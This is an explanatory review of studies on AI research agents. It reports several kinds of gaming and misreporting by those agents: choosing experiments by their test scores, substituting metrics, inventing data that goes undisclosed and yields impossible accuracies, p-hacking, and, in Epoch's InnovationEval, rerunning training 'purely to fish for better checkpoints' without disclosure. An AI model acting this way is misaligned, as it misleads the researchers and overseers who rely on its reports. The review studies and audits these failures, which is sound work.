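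The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both metrics, but in 16 of its 40 runs it reported neither. It substituted F1 score (a common measure that balances missed cases against false alarms), training loss or a metric of its own. Training loss is a poor substitute because it measures error on examples the model has already learned from. The problem was again partly due to the instructions, which told agents to use metrics "like" the two provided but also required final results on those two. Luo and colleagues describe the choices as arbitrary and found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but the substitutions still make these papers' results hard to compare with other work.

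### Impossible scores and undisclosed data

Another experiment tested for data leakage, here meaning use of the test data during training. Luo and colleagues took a single dataset and randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels without telling the agents. In some runs they flipped labels only in the validation and test data, and in others they flipped them in the training data too. A method that has learned the original labelling rule perfectly will disagree with every flipped label, so its test accuracy should be about 80% with 20% noise and about 70% with 30% noise. A score far above that ceiling indicates a problem, such as leakage.

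In one of its 20 runs, Agent Laboratory reported 71%, above the 70% ceiling. The code showed that it had used only part of the supplied data. In another run, it made its own artificial dataset to save time and reported 66%, which was below the ceiling. Neither paper mentioned the change to the data. Many of the other runs were unsuccessful, and five of the 20 methods scored within half a point of the 50% expected from guessing.

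The AI Scientist v2's results looked more suspicious. Three of its 20 runs reported 100% accuracy and a fourth reported 97.5%, although the ceilings were 70% or 80%. Luo and colleagues found that in these runs, and in a fifth that exceeded its ceiling by only 0.3 points, the system had used only part of the data or generated new data. A small sample alone is unlikely to explain the perfect scores. With 20% of labels flipped, a method that knew the rule would get all of 20 test examples right only about 1% of the time. The system more likely tested on clean data that it had made itself. The finished papers sometimes did not disclose this.

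Luo and colleagues counted a score well above the ceiling as evidence of leakage. Only the code showed that these scores had another cause, and they concluded that neither system had peeked at the test data. Readers are misled about as much in either case, because a paper that reports 100% on a named dataset is wrong whether the system trained on the test examples or replaced them.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the systems' internal feedback rewards quick solutions with high scores. They didn't test this, and the design of The AI Scientist v2 suggests a more mundane explanation. According to Yamada and colleagues, its tuning stage ends only when experiments have run successfully on at least two datasets, and the leakage task supplied only one. The system's instructions also tell it to get a simple version working before trying anything more ambitious, which could encourage it to start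 with a small sample. A system following these rules might invent a second dataset without regard to how the results would look. That would explain why it invented data, but not why it left that data out of the paper.

### Which experiment gets reported

Both systems run many experiments and use a language model to decide which ones to build on. In Agent Laboratory, the model scores each program from 0 to 1 based on the plan, the code and the output. In The AI Scientist v2, the model compares the candidates and picks the best based on performance, the course of training and the quality of the plots. The model has access to test results in both systems, so they could be choosing experiments by their test scores.

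To find out whether the systems used test scores to choose between experiments, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects from each system and took five experiments from each project. They chose experiments with a clear ranking, so that the best on training and validation data was also the best on test data. Then they reversed the test scores and left everything else alone. Suppose the best experiment had scored 90% on validation and 89% on test, and the worst 70% and 69%. After the swap, the best would have 90% and 69%, and the worst 70% and 89%. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices as before.

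They presented each set of five to the system's scoring model ten times with the original scores and ten times with the reversed ones, which gave 200 trials per condition:

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
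| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst experiment under the original scores, but picked it about half the time when that experiment had the highest test score. This is roughly what would happen if the system followed the test ranking in 60% of trials and the validation ranking in the other 40%. It would then pick the best experiment 33% of the time and the worst 49%.

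Agent Laboratory also moved away from the best experiment, but it spread its choices over the other four instead of mainly picking the one with the top test score. This may be because its scoring model is supposed to judge how well a program carries out the plan, while the other system's model looks for the best performance. Some of the shift could also be caution, since a large gap between validation and test scores often means that a method has overfitted, or learned accidental features of its data. But caution wouldn't justify choosing an experiment that did badly on both training and validation.

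The 200 trials come from only 20 projects, so they are less informative than 200 separate projects would be, and the paper's very small p-values overstate the certainty. This hardly matters for The AI Scientist v2, because its change from 0% to 49% is so large.

This is the strongest evidence in the study that an agent's choice depended on a favorable result. The fault lies as much in the scaffold as in the language model. Developers could fix it without retraining anything by withholding test results from the scoring model, so that it could not select on them. The AI Scientist v2 repeats its selected experiments with new random seeds, which reduces the effect of lucky training runs. But if it repeats them on the same test data, an experiment that happened to suit those test examples will keep its advantage.

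Luo and colleagues didn't measure how much this selection inflates a reported score. With 10,000 test examples, as in their dataset, the inflation from luck would be small. If five methods were all truly 80% accurate and their errors were independent, the best of the five would score about half a point too high on average. With 1,000 examples, the best would score about one and a half points too high.

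Larger studies suggest a modest but real effect. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers 2,047 datasets, found that using held-out scores to choose among models, settings or seeds raised AUC, a common accuracy measure, by 0.013 to 0.045. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which agents entered past machine learning competitions. Choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points.

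### Auditing the logs and code

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an automatic auditor could detect these problems. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, instructions for spotting each of the four flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 cases, half of which had the flaw. The auditor classified each case twice, once from the paper alone and once with the trace logs and code as well.

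| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Flaws caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Half the cases had the flaw, and when given only the paper, the auditor did no better overall than the 50% accuracy of guessing. This makes sense for a flaw like post-hoc selection, because the discarded experiments appear only in the logs. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every agent-written paper.

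The 74% would be less useful in practice, because flawed papers may make up much less than half of what an auditor sees. Suppose that one project in five has a particular flaw and that the auditor examines 1,000 projects with their logs and code. Using the rounded overall rates:

- 200 projects have the flaw, and the auditor catches 78% of them, or 156;
- 800 projects don't, and the auditor wrongly flags 30% of them, or 240;
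- of the 396 flagged projects, 156 (39%) really have the flaw.

About three in five flags would be false. An auditor that approved every project would be right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for this one, but it would catch no flaws. The real auditor is more helpful when it finds no problem. Of the 604 projects it passes, 44 have the flaw, so a pass lowers the probability of a flaw from 20% to about 7%. If the auditor saw only the paper, a flag would raise that probability to only about 21%.

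Checking for all four flaws at once makes false alarms more common. If the auditor's errors on the four checks were independent, a project with none of the flaws would have only a 23% chance of passing all four. A journal could use such an auditor to decide which papers a person should examine, but it could not reject papers based on the auditor's flags alone. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 30% to about 5%, at the same detection rate, for four out of five flags to be correct.

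Even these rates may not hold for real papers. The two systems rarely or never produced leakage or metric misuse, so the researchers inserted these flaws by hand, changing the code and then editing the logs to match. An inserted flaw may be more obvious than a natural one. The auditor also knew which flaw to look for each time. On the other hand, the published instructions for detecting post-hoc selection end with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage. If the researchers used that wording in the experiment, it could have lowered the auditor's score on post-hoc selection, which was the worst of the four.

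Newer auditors still depend on well-organized records. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gave the same auditors the records of several research systems. They detected errors less accurately in the records of Kosmos, another AI scientist, and of a general coding agent than in DiscoveryAgent's own. Kosmos had left 50 separate packages of notebooks and transcripts, and the coding agent had left a single unstructured folder. Even auditors that used a recent model, GPT-5.6-Sol, missed errors when the evidence was scattered across the logs of several experiments. The comparison comes from DiscoveryAgent's own developers, but it suggests that a journal should specify how agents keep their logs as well as ask for them.

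### How summaries changed the findings

Luo and colleagues are less careful in their conclusion than in the main text. They conclude that the study provides evidence of all four failure modes, including data leakage and metric misuse. But in the main text, they write that neither system peeked at the test data, that they found no evidence of deliberate metric misuse, and that Agent Laboratory favored neither easy nor hard benchmarks.

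Popular accounts of the study go further than the paper. In a short talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025), one of the study's three authors, said that the systems peek at test data. The written summary of the talk adds that they "cherry-pick easier benchmarks while avoiding representative ones". This second claim is a possible reading of The AI Scientist v2's choices when it could see the best scores, but it is wrong for Agent Laboratory.

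The Undark magazine article *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports the impossible accuracy scores correctly. But it says both systems sometimes claimed to have used the original dataset when they had made up their own, whereas Luo and colleagues say only that the papers failed to disclose the change. The article also includes cherry-picked datasets and selective reporting among the pitfalls the team identified, without mentioning that one system mostly chose datasets in the order they were listed.

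### Newer models

Luo and colleagues tested only two systems, on one invented task, and the language models those systems used are now well out of date. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini because its usual model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was no longer available. It gets its feedback from GPT-4o by default. No one seems to have published a direct replication of the four experiments on current models.

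The closest later test is *SciIntegrity-Bench*, which ran seven models from about the start of 2026, including GPT 5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It has three scenarios for each type of misconduct, so each type had 21 runs. In these runs, the models never peeked at test data or reported only favorable metrics, and they chose easy benchmarks without justification once (4.8%). These results are encouraging, but zero cases in only 21 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%.

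AI agents still invent data. In one scenario, Claude received a machine sensor file that contained only column headings. It reported loading 2,400 rows, calculated statistics for them and issued a maintenance schedule, without telling the reader that the data did not exist. Pressure to misbehave may also matter. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) found that models made the wrong decision about one time in three under the strongest pressure tested.

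*SciIntegrity-Bench* couldn't have detected the two clearest effects in the older study, the order effect and post-hoc selection. Each choice looks acceptable by itself, so an order effect shows up only when researchers shuffle the options and repeat the run. The benchmark's minimal agent also had no separate model for scoring experiments, the part of the scaffold where Luo and colleagues found post-hoc selection.

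Studies outside research tasks show that list order still influences newer models, though not uniformly. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), shopping agents chose the first of two products in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else distinguished the products. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found a much larger effect when models chose between software tools with identical descriptions, but one model favored the second tool in a different setup. The bias seems to get worse with longer lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options, and their answers moved toward the start of the list as it grew. The main contrary evidence is *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), in which most models showed little preference for early positions in a list of 48 titles, and less than humans did.

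A research agent usually has more information than a list of random names. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ideas behind 152 recent conference papers and asked it to plan the experiments. They then compared each plan with a list of the human authors' decisions, scoring each decision 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. The average score was 0.52 for the aims of the experiments, 0.36 for baselines and 0.33 for the evaluation protocol, which includes the metrics. The agent tended to choose commonly used models and standard metrics instead of ones suited to the research question.

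A choice that differs from the human authors' isn't necessarily worse, and a standard metric at least makes results easy to compare. The agent had no results when it wrote its plans, so the pattern looks more like habit than a search for flattering results. There are signs of selection when current models can see results before they choose. Gunsilius and colleagues found that, in simulated data with no real effects, Claude Sonnet reported a statistically significant result 74% of the time and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time.

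## Data-analysis agents choosing among defensible analyses

A statistical result is conventionally called significant if its p-value is below 0.05. When there is no real effect, an analysis planned in advance will still reach that threshold about 5% of the time. Trying several analyses and reporting the one with the lowest p-value, which statisticians call p-hacking, makes such false positives more common. They can also become more common when a researcher runs only one analysis but would have chosen another if the data had looked different. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the "garden of forking paths".

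Researchers who make different reasonable choices can reach different conclusions from the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites an experiment in which 29 teams checked whether soccer referees gave more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

### The same decisions under other names

The choices behind a statistical analysis make up its specification. Most of them have a counterpart in machine learning:

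| Choice in a data analysis | Counterpart in a machine learning comparison |
|---|---|
| Which outcome to measure | Metric |
| Which group to compare with | Baseline |
| Which people, places or years to include | Benchmark, or the part of it to use |
| Which other differences to adjust for | Whether to match the budgets |
| Which estimate to report | Which run or checkpoint to report |

Data analysis is easier to study than model training because a regression takes seconds, while a training run can take hours. Researchers can also make data with no real effect and count how often an agent finds one anyway.

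The software package *p-hacking-skills* includes an artificial dataset of this kind, with 25,920 specifications that a referee might accept. Of these, 1,268 (4.9%) give a significant result, about as many as expected by chance. But an agent can often find one with a short search. A program that starts from a sensible specification, changes one choice at a time and stops at the first significant result finds one on 64% of such datasets, after trying about 25 specifications.

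### How agents respond to pressure

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, tested whether agents would search for significance on request. According to *p-hacking-skills*, they ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct. Both complied when asked to explore alternatives and report the most significant one as an "upper-bound" estimate. The agents wrote programs that looped through combinations of settings and ranked the results by significance.

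*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that, in both this study and the one by Bertran and colleagues, neutral prompts and prompts that only hinted at a direction moved the estimates only modestly.

Complying with the second request can be legitimate. An upper bound can tell readers how much an estimate depends on its assumptions, as long as the agent labels it as the largest result of a search and reports the search. An agent's refusal rate is a poor guide to how it will behave in ordinary research, because people running machine learning projects don't ask for misconduct. They ask the agent to find the best configuration, which is much closer to the request that both agents accepted.

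A prompt can also change an agent's conclusion without changing its statistical analysis. The blog post *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which a prompt that invited confirmation raised the share of verdicts supporting the hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The agent ran the same analysis but left out some of the rules for reaching a verdict. In another experiment the post describes, a similar prompt raised Codex's accuracy on findings that could be reproduced from 62.1% to 74.1%, but lowered its accuracy on those that could not from 90% to 60%. This looks more like a general tendency to answer "yes" than a change in the quality of the analysis.

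### Many agents, one dataset

Bertran and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 analyses to measure how much agents disagree. They used the soccer data, data from an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down, and survey data on whether people who watch more TV news hold more consistent political views. For each dataset they fixed the exact quantity to estimate, so that agents could not disagree just because they answered different questions. The agents still chose how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which statistical model to use.

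Four language models worked under five prompts. One prompt was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, one described it as implausible, one asked for specifications that supported it, and one openly encouraged p-hacking. A separate agent audited every transcript, because in pilot runs some agents had invented their results and others had recalled the published soccer findings instead of analyzing the data.

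Even among the runs that passed the audit, estimates for the TV question ranged from negative to positive. The prompt that encouraged p-hacking raised the share of runs supporting the hypothesis by 34 percentage points on the TV question and 66 on the programming question, compared with the most skeptical prompt. Most of this increase came from telling agents to search. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect.

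The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the p-hacking prompt and 23% of those with the neutral one. This narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models under test. It rejected only 5% of its own runs with the neutral prompt, compared with 19 to 29% for the other three models. Sonnet may have been the best analyst of the four, but it could also have missed mistakes that it tends to make itself.

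Agents also had to choose the measure in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). The experiment gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a stock market fund and six hypotheses about how the market had changed. Some agents measured trading volume in shares and others in dollars. If the share price rises, dollar volume can go up while fewer shares change hands, so the two measures can support opposite conclusions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 also consistently preferred different methods. A person who picks a model for a project may therefore be picking some of the project's metrics too.

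### How a stated belief changes an analysis

Miao and colleagues tracked the agents' choices as the agents made them. They used four questions on which human researchers disagree: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they wrote short descriptions of two researchers with opposing beliefs and gave each description to 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every agent received the same data and the same instruction to analyze it rigorously, and none was told to search for a particular result.

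Each agent worked through ten rounds, fitting ten specifications per round, and could see all earlier results. It then chose one of the 100 as its finding. On all four questions, the opposing agents reported different results, in line with their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the average gap between the two sides was 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analyzed the same survey. The gap in statistical significance was about nine times the gap between the human researchers.

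The logs show that the two sides had nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between them grew over the following rounds, and again when the agents chose what to report. Two agents on opposite sides saw almost the same small negative association between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were responsible and adjusted for them. That adjustment is defensible, but the agent made it because it doubted the first result. An agent whose view that result supported would have had no reason to look further.

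An agent developing a machine learning method could do the same thing. If it expects the method to work, it will look for a bug or a better setting after a loss but not after a win.

Miao and colleagues repeated the immigration test after shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any real link with welfare support. The remaining gap of 0.008 was less than half the original, but real differences in the data could not explain it. The gap also persisted when they used a different model and when they fixed the quantity to estimate.

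This seems to conflict with Bertran and colleagues' finding that a stated opinion matters little. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Miao and colleagues made every agent fit 100 specifications and pick one, whereas Bertran and colleagues let agents decide how much to explore. If Bertran's agents mostly stopped early, they would resemble Miao's agents in the first round, when there was almost no gap. The studies also used different prompt wording and models, so this is only a plausible explanation. Varying the number of rounds would test it.

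### Whether reviewers could tell

An AI reviewer, GPT-5.4, found no major error in 137 of the 160 final reports (86%) and passed the two sides at similar rates. Miao and colleagues also had people with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields check 40 of the analyses. Three people reviewed each analysis, and 31 of the 40 (78%) received a pass from at least two of them.

These figures support the claim that opposing conclusions can all look sound, but they are weaker evidence that the analyses were sound. The reviewers saw a structured summary, not the code, so they could not have caught a programming mistake. They also agreed with each other only weakly. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random would agree about as often. The AI review may have been a useful filter, but this comparison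 is little evidence that it caught the same faults people did.

### The Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues propose using the variety of possible analyses to judge any single result. Their procedure, the Agentic Bootstrap, has five steps:

1. A language model reads the question and writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents take on each description and analyze the data independently. For immigration there were 20 per description, or 60 in all.
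3. The software logs every specification they try, including those they discard. The 60 agents produced about 6,000.
4. Other agents criticize, repair and review each specification, and discard those with major errors. This left 4,392.
5. The researcher compares the reported result with this collection.

The comparison gives a number called the m-value. For a reported result *t*,

*m* = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result ≤ *t*, share of analyses with a result ≥ *t*).

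An m-value measures how unusual a result would be if the researcher kept the same data but changed the analysis, whereas a p-value measures how unusual it would be with new data and the same analysis. One human team had reported an effect of immigration 12.2 standard errors below zero. That result's m-value was 0.03, which means that about 1.5% of the agents' analyses, or roughly 65, produced results at least as negative.

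The middle 95% of the agents' results ran from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above, so the data could support a significant effect in either direction. Measured as effect sizes, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. The choice of analysis therefore made the results vary more than chance differences in who answered the survey. The exercise cost about $100.

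It also showed which choices mattered. Specifications that measured the stock of immigrants already in a country tended strongly toward negative conclusions, while those that measured new arrivals tended toward positive ones. A program given only the list of choices could predict the sign of the result well (AUC 0.92). Readers could use this to debate which measure of immigration is right, which is more productive than debating which p-value to believe.

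### What an unusual result means

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the human analyses had been typical of the agents' collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the significant human results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

Some human results may fall outside the agents' range for reasons other than selection. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried, and that alone might put some of them outside the range. The agents' specifications had also gone through repair and review, including checks on how they calculated standard errors, while the human ones were compared as reported. A human analysis that underestimated its standard error would have an extreme result even if nobody had selected it.

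The human results ranked in almost the same order when the collection was rebuilt with GPT-5.4 (correlation 0.93). This is weaker support than it seems, because an m-value depends only on where a result falls in the collection. Two collections with similar midpoints will therefore produce similar rankings, even if both leave out the same good analyses.

A small m-value is therefore a reason to ask why an analysis differs from the rest. The difference may come from selection, or from an expert's knowledge of a problem in the data that the agents missed.

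### Mistakes that raise the score

These methods assume that reviewers can remove the bad analyses first. Removing analyses with data leakage is important because leakage tends to improve results. *LeakBench* (2026) tests agents that build models to predict medical outcomes. Leakage here means using information that a doctor would not have at the time of the prediction, such as the patient's eventual length of stay in hospital. The agents with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed the leakage audit. In one case, on real records from several hospitals, the score fell from 0.28 to 0.14 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the leak was removed.

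Some of these agents were simple programs that kept adding whichever variable most improved the validation score. They picked leaking variables, so leakage doesn't require a motive to look good. All the language model setups leaked too, although they passed 67 to 83% of the individual checks.

Other leaks do less damage. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured five kinds of leak on eight datasets, and the worst raised AUC by an average of 2.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.6 to 4.9). But someone who runs many agents and keeps the best score will tend to keep runs with leaks, so even a small advantage matters.

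Agents can also introduce errors before the statistical analysis, when they use a language model to label the data. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and missed effects were more common than false positives. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. The models are now old, and the more accurate ones made fewer errors. But a machine learning agent still has to choose a model and prompt whenever it uses a language model to grade outputs, and both are part of the metric.

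### Reporting the whole spread

Bertran and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis also publish the results of alternative specifications and the exact prompts. Readers could then see whether a conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice, and researchers would find it harder to present one lucky specification as the only one.

Running agents many times can also show how much a published method leaves unspecified. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written specification of one human team from the soccer study and let them fill in the rest. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so in that case the undocumented choices hardly mattered. An evaluator could do the same with an agent-written machine learning paper, and a wide spread in the results would show which details the paper should have specified.

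It is harder to draw a conclusion from the spread. On immigration, 71% of the agents' specifications gave a negative estimate, but this doesn't mean the effect has a 71% chance of being negative. If the agents had measured new arrivals more often, the percentage would probably have been lower. The blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) raises a similar doubt about what anyone should conclude from such an analysis, after its author asked Claude Code to run one on their own study.

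Cost is another obstacle in machine learning. The 60 immigration runs cost about $1.70 each, whereas 60 runs at the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each six-day project would cost $180,000. A cheaper version would avoid new training by reusing the trained models and varying only the metric, the test data and the checkpoint. It would not cover baseline tuning, which was the main fault in several of the human re-tests.

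### When every agent has the same habit

A narrow spread can also be misleading. Suppose that 60 agents compare a new training method with a standard one, and all of them tune only the new method. They use different datasets and metrics, and report gains of five to nine points. The gain looks robust, but it would disappear if anyone tuned the baseline. An agent that did tune it and found a tie would have a very small m-value, so its result would look suspicious even though it was the only fair comparison.

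Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that models may share blind spots from their training data. Using several model families should help, though models trained on the same papers may have learned the same habits. Giving agents opposing beliefs is another way to widen the range of analyses they try. In the immigration study, each side favored the measures that suited its view, so together they used a wider range of measures than either would have alone. Someone running a machine learning evaluation could tell half the agents that the standard method is probably better, which would give them a reason to tune it.

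Gunsilius and colleagues replay an agent on altered data, which can show whether its choice of analysis depends on the results but not whether it favors one analysis out of habit. Given data from a well-known study of the minimum wage and asked for the most compelling result, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favorable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because the list of tests itself depended on the data.

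The selection ratio λ can be used to correct a p-value. If there is no real effect, Bayes' rule gives

probability of a p-value this low, given that the agent chose this analysis = λ × *p*.

With a λ of 2.42, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.07, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the method reduced the false-positive rate to near 5%. But if an agent always makes the same choice, the method leaves its p-value unchanged, even if the choice is poor.

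Data with a known answer can reveal some shared habits. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose altering the data in reasonable ways to check whether an agent can tell signal from noise. In machine learning, an evaluator could give the agent a "new method" that is really the standard method under another name. A fair comparison should end in a tie, apart from random variation between runs, so a consistent win for the "new" method would mean the agent had favored it. The evaluator would have to disguise the copy well, because an agent might recognize it from the code.

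## Repeated training runs and inflated gains in Epoch AI's InnovationEval

The research group Epoch AI found a similar case in a real project, an evaluation called InnovationEval that asked agents to invent a new way of training language models. One agent claimed a gain for a method that had no real effect. Owen and Bye, who reported the results in October 2026, attributed the apparent gain to random variation between training runs. Epoch had supplied the baseline and the main metrics, so the agents had much less freedom than in an open-ended task, but they could still rerun almost the same experiment until it gave a good result.

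### The task and the human comparison

Developers use post-training to improve a language model after it has learned to predict text, for example to make it better at programming. In InnovationEval, an agent starts with a strong existing post-training method and has to develop a new technique that scores higher. It comes up with ideas, codes them, trains models, studies the results and revises until it succeeds or gives up. It has no internet access and can use 3,000 GPU-hours, which is 75 times the budget for one attempt in TasteVal and enough to run eight graphics processors for about two weeks.

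Epoch compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique that human researchers had recently published in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In SDPO, a language model attempts a problem, receives feedback such as a correct solution, and then processes the attempt again with that feedback included. Training moves the model's original predictions toward the ones it makes with the feedback.

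The two agents in the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. The test was whether they could find any new technique with gains comparable to SDPO's, so they didn't have to rediscover SDPO itself.

Owen and Bye give the results as a share of SDPO's gain over the baseline, so 0% matches the baseline and 100% matches SDPO. Epoch set both reference points, so an agent cannot raise its share by leaving the baseline untuned.

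### What the agents could still choose

The agents still decided how many times to train with each method, which checkpoint to report, how long to train and how to describe earlier work.

Repeated runs are misleading when an agent reports only the best one, and saving checkpoints gives it more scores to choose from. Ten runs that each save 20 checkpoints produce 200 scores, although checkpoints from the same run tend to be similar.

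Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new questions removes only some of this luck. The checkpoint may have scored well because it happened to suit the original test questions, and that advantage disappears on new ones. But it may also have scored well because its training run happened to go well, in which case it is a better model and will do better on new questions too. That gain still isn't due to the method, because the next person to use it would probably get an ordinary run. To measure the method, an evaluator has to train with it several more times and average the results.

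A lucky run raises an agent's score on Epoch's scale more when SDPO's gain over the baseline is smaller. One extra point would add 10 percentage points to the agent's share of that gain if SDPO beat the baseline by ten points, but 33 if SDPO beat it by three.

If a new technique makes each training step slower, comparing results after the same number of steps gives the technique more computing time than the baseline.

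How a write-up describes earlier work affects which baselines readers expect, as well as who gets credit. Readers who are told that a technique is a variant of an older one will want to know whether it beats the older one, but they have no reason to ask for that baseline if the write-up presents the technique as new.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did

Both agents struggled to make progress and started repeating nearly identical training runs. In the transcripts, both recognized that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

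Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, so the improvement Fable 5 claimed was entirely noise. Sol achieved a small improvement on the main metrics, but seems to have done so by copying earlier methods it had access to.

Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, for only some of the metrics. A careful reader might have doubted those results, but would have needed the number of runs, their average and their spread to correct them. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, so its readers had no reason to doubt its results.

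This evidence is clearer than most of what Luo and colleagues found in older systems, because the transcripts include working notes in which Fable 5 wrote that its purpose was a better score. Luo and colleagues had to infer a preference for high test scores from the choices the older systems made.

Fable 5 has also found real improvements elsewhere. In the image-classifier test described in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, it was the only one of three models that could improve on the fastest existing solution. Each training run took less than two seconds, so an agent or an auditor could repeat it hundreds of times and average out the noise. Post-training a language model takes far longer, so an agent with a fixed budget has to choose between trying a new idea and checking an old one, and repeating the work is expensive for an evaluator.

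### From 35% to 15% of SDPO's gains

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. Owen and Bye reduced this to 15% by correcting for two things.

Owen and Bye excluded any gains Sol got from repeated runs, because the task was to invent a technique and such gains are not part of one. Sol's method also made training significantly slower, so they compared scores at similar wall-clock times, meaning the time that had passed since training began.

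Their summary gives only the combined effect of these corrections. The following example uses invented scores to show how the two corrections could produce such a drop. Suppose the baseline scores 50 and SDPO scores 60 after 10 hours of training. The agent's method is slower and needs 16 hours to complete the same number of steps.

| Result used for the agent's method | Score | Share of SDPO's gain |
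|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint from all runs, at 16 hours | 53.5 | 35% |
| Average of all runs, at 16 hours | 52.5 | 25% |
| Average of all runs, at 10 hours | 51.5 | 15% |

Replacing the best checkpoint with the average removes the benefit of the reruns, and taking the score at 10 hours removes that of the extra training time. The real corrections may have differed in size, and the generous figure of 35% may already have excluded some of the gain from reruns.

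An evaluator could also match the times by giving every method 16 hours. If the baseline then reached 51.5 and SDPO reached 61, the agent's share would be (52.5 − 51.5) / (61 − 51.5), or about 11%. Both comparisons are fair, but their results differ because the methods improve at different rates. The evaluator, like an agent, should therefore choose the time limit before seeing the results.

Wall-clock time can also be criticized as a measure of cost, because it depends on the quality of the code, and a first version is often slow for reasons an engineer could fix. Matching the number of training examples instead would penalize a good idea less for being inefficiently programmed, though anyone who uses the method still has to pay for the processor time.

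Matching by time does not exempt SDPO from its own costs. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), a later paper that builds on SDPO, gives the strength of the training signal for each token (a word or part of a word) as

log [ *P*(token | question, feedback, answer so far) / *P*(token | question, answer so far) ].

The signal is positive when the feedback makes the token more likely and negative when it makes the token less likely. Calculating it takes extra time because the model has to process each answer both with and without the feedback. A comparison by number of steps would not account for this extra time, or for that of Sol's method.

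The corrections removed four-sevenths of Sol's apparent gain. Epoch's main conclusion holds without them, because even the uncorrected 35% is far below what the human researchers achieved. The corrections would matter more for a stronger agent. If one appeared to match SDPO exactly, the same proportional cut would leave it at 43%.

### Overstated novelty

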